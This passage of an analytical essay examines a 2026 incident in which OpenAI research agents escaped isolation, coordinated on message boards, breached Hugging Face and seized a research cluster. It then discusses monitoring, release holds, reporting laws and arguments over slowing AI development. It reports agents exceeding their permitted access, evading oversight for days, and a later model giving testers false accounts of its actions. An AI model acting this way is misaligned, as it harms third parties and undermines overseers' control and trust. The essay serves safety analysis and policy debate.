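Suppose that before the tests an analyst had estimated that each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside company, and had treated the agents as independent. With 1,200 agents, the analyst would expect about one attacker. The chance of ten or more would be below 1 in a million, and the chance of 700 would be practically zero.

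The figure of 1 in 1,000 might have been right as an average. If all 1,200 agents join an attack in one test out of a thousand and none do in the others, each agent still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking. The error is to assume that the agents were independent, as it would be for reactor pumps that share a common cause of failure. These agents ran on a few similar models, faced the same kind of impossible exercise and used the same internal service. Once they could read each other's messages, they also influenced each other directly. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

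Some agents refused, and a few wrote that the attack was clearly unethical. Their refusals made little difference, because the others could carry on with the information already on the board. If the agents had worked independently, each refusal would have reduced the harm a little.

Testing agents one at a time would also have underestimated what they could do. METR judged that the group achieved several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success, because the results would help the other agents.

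A better estimate would count the whole round of tests as one trial, like an update sent to a fleet of cars. Even 20 rounds without an incident would then be weak evidence about the next round.

### What limited the harm

Isolation failed first. OpenAI had tested the barrier around the agents, but they got through it by combining flaws that nobody knew about.

The next safeguard should have been monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that read its models' reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also tested the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that they could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. Both results are probably too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitors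 using what it had learned from this incident, and the next failure may look different. Still, a risk estimate that counted these safeguards would have been badly wrong, because OpenAI was not using them in these tests.

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, did most of the containment. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's detection system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. The agents had reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

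Luck also helped, in two ways that nobody can count on next time. Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same moment early on 12 July, including those of every main coordinator that METR identified, and METR does not know why. The agents were also looking for information about a scorer and were not trying to destroy anything.

Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. After it shut the agents out, they turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained full control of a research cluster before OpenAI noticed them on 19 July.

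### Tighter isolation and a pause in training

OpenAI responded by stopping its most capable models from running code in its research systems, then letting each kind of work resume once it met stricter rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

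The new barriers are designed so that breaking through one does not give access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also removed some services that many agents had shared, which directly reduces the chance that separate agents will fail together. Both changes make a repeat of the July break-in less likely, but neither removes the risk from undiscovered flaws.

Monitoring is meant to catch what other safeguards miss. OpenAI now requires it for all training and tests that involve tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident. After a top-priority alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the work being monitored.

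The new system was soon tested on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had designed it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The alert came much sooner than in July, when the agents went unnoticed for eleven days after setting up their second message board. But the response was still slow compared with the agents. In July more than 50 of them had joined the main board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one. If the September alert was top-priority, staff also far exceeded their own 30-minute limit.

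OpenAI then halted training, tests and tool use with its most powerful models for a second time. It had built better monitoring during the August pause, but escape was still possible.

### Holding back a release

In August OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, because it might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay on 7 August, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and the company let only a small group of trusted testers use the model's strongest hacking abilities.

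OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived testers more than its predecessor had, sometimes by giving a false account of what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

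Jain described a trade-off between two things users want from a model: persisting with difficult tasks and stopping where its permission ends. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up. The July agents had also gone wrong by persisting, continuing with impossible exercises until they were attacking another company.

Shelving the model protected the public from its faults but did nothing about the risk inside the company, where the July incident began with a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It also left GPT-6 Astra in use, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

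OpenAI published no probability of harm for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk it would have accepted. The decision still shows that a developer can refuse to release a model because of observed misbehaviour, without first estimating how often the misbehaviour would lead to disaster.

### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

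Neither deadline would have stopped this attack, which lasted about three days. OpenAI announced its involvement two days after its own alert, sooner than either general deadline would require. Most of the delay came before the alert, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident has no effect until someone recognises the incident. An OpenAI team had seen the first signs in late May, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

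SB 53's definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A few messages between agents in May were the most useful warning OpenAI had, but they probably would not have qualified.

Reporting mostly helps other companies, because they can fix the same weakness before their own agents find it. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log all such incidents and investigate the worst, preferably with outside researchers. INPO organised this kind of shared learning for nuclear plants.

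How much others learn from an incident depends on what investigators are free to examine. OpenAI set the dates that METR could study and could remove confidential material from METR's report. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's fixes would work, the two things other developers would most like to know. METR says its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about the text, though it stands by its conclusions. A law requiring outside investigation of serious incidents would reduce that pressure.

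### Pacing the frontier

A company that repairs its test environments may still not be safe if its models improve faster than its safeguards. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

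Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a group of agents as misaligned as those in July but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet.

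Suppose models reach a new level of capability every three months, but safeguards for each level take six months to develop. After two years, models have advanced eight levels and safeguards cover only four. Slowing to one level every six months would let the safeguards keep up, but only if companies used the extra time for safety work. Otherwise they would reach the same dangers later, no better prepared.

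Amodei accepts this point. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous agents from the weak models of that time. They can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly describes pacing as giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her but adds that nothing guarantees the companies will take that time.

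His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Such evaluators could check whether a company runs its monitors on every test, which OpenAI had failed to do in July, but they could not tell whether the monitors would catch a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

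The other steps depend on rivals and governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) quotes a security executive who does not believe they will stop improving their models. Anthropic's own record gives some reason for doubt, because in February it withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control.

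### Learning from failures that people survive

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction estimates as a basis for policy, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody can foresee every way in which AI will go wrong. They say governments should therefore put much of their effort into resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering quickly. They favour stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures help whether a failure comes from a criminal, a bug or a misaligned agent, so governments can adopt them without estimating the probability of each.

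They are sceptical of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because it leaves everyone dependent on a few companies not failing. Hugging Face's experience supports them. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours what would normally take days. An attacker could use the same model, so this is evidence that defenders need access to capable AI, but not that open access is safer overall.

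Resilience works only if people survive the failure and learn from it. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials, but nobody could repair the damage from an engineered pandemic that killed a large part of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to learn from smaller accidents. If they are wrong about the speed, or if the first serious failure is also the worst, there may be no smaller accidents that people can learn from in time.

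People also have to recognise a warning when they get one. The outage in early July was a warning that did little harm, but OpenAI's security team treated it as an ordinary security problem, repaired the service and restarted the tests. The agents were communicating again by 8 July. OpenAI stopped and investigated properly only after an attack on another company.

### Safety measures that postpone the fall

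The same reasoning can be used to argue against safety work. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne assume that AI will eventually fail whatever people do, that it will do more harm the more powerful it is when it fails, and that safety measures allow it to become more powerful before then. If all three assumptions are true, safety measures increase the expected harm. Likewise, a climber who is certain to fall would be better off falling from two metres than using equipment that lets her reach twenty before she falls.

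The July incident makes the argument easier to take seriously. It frightened the industry while the agents were still too weak to do much damage. If OpenAI's barriers had been slightly better and had held until 2028, the first break-in might have involved far more capable agents and caught everyone unprepared.

Cappelen and his colleagues consider three replies. The first, which they call optimism, is that failure is not inevitable. This has some force, because a risk that never reaches zero can still add up to a small total. If the chance of disaster is 1% this year and halves every year, the chance of ever having one is below 2%. But safeguards would have to keep improving at that rate while AI became more powerful, and Cappelen and his colleagues doubt that fallible people can achieve the near-perfection this requires.

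The second reply, mitigation, is that safety measures can make a failure less harmful instead of only delaying it. A limit on how many records an agent can change reduces the damage, as a rope shortens a climber's fall. This answers the argument as long as the limit holds, but a more powerful system may be able to remove it. The third reply, holism, is to judge safety measures together, since one may make up for the dangers of another. But any balance between the power of AI and its safeguards may shift, and a single bad period could be enough to cause a disaster.

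The incident of 20 September suggests another answer, that a safeguard can provide the warning without the damage if it records the failures it prevents. Monitoring stopped the escape within hours, and OpenAI still paused its work and published what had happened. The third assumption is most plausible for safeguards that hide failures, such as training that teaches a model to behave well only when watched. Part of the problem remains even with good records, because companies may pay less attention to a near miss than to a disaster.

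### Stopping instead of managing

Some people conclude that developers who cannot rule out an irreversible disaster should stop rather than try to manage the risk. They argue that containment, reporting and recovery all depend on having another chance, and there would be none after human extinction. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) also quotes his account of safety researchers who feel trapped because less careful people may replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

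Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are large. In his first essay, he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also objects to treating the odds of disaster as fixed, since developers can change them by how they build and test their models.

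Delay would do real harm, but that alone does not rule it out. Suppose a million people would die because medical progress was delayed by a year. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 8,000. Nobody can estimate the reduction that precisely. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a late cure still helps everyone who lives to see it. That is a good reason to accept a delay despite its harms if it would probably reduce the danger, but not if it would merely give a less careful developer the lead.

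The argument about rivals is strongest against a company that stops alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 6 if both wait and 4 if both race, while a company that races alone gains 10 and leaves the other with nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 4 instead of 6. An agreement that each can verify would let them both wait. The danger from rivals is therefore a reason to seek such an agreement, and it counts against an enforced worldwide halt only if enforcement would fail.

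It may well fail, given the distrust between the United States and China. But companies have more freedom to slow down than the argument implies. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, delayed one model and shelved another without a binding agreement with its competitors. These measures were short or partial, so they are weak evidence of whether a company could sustain a delay of years.

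Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI has likewise promised to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot adequately safeguard. Each company would decide for itself when the danger is great enough to act, even though it has the most to lose from stopping.
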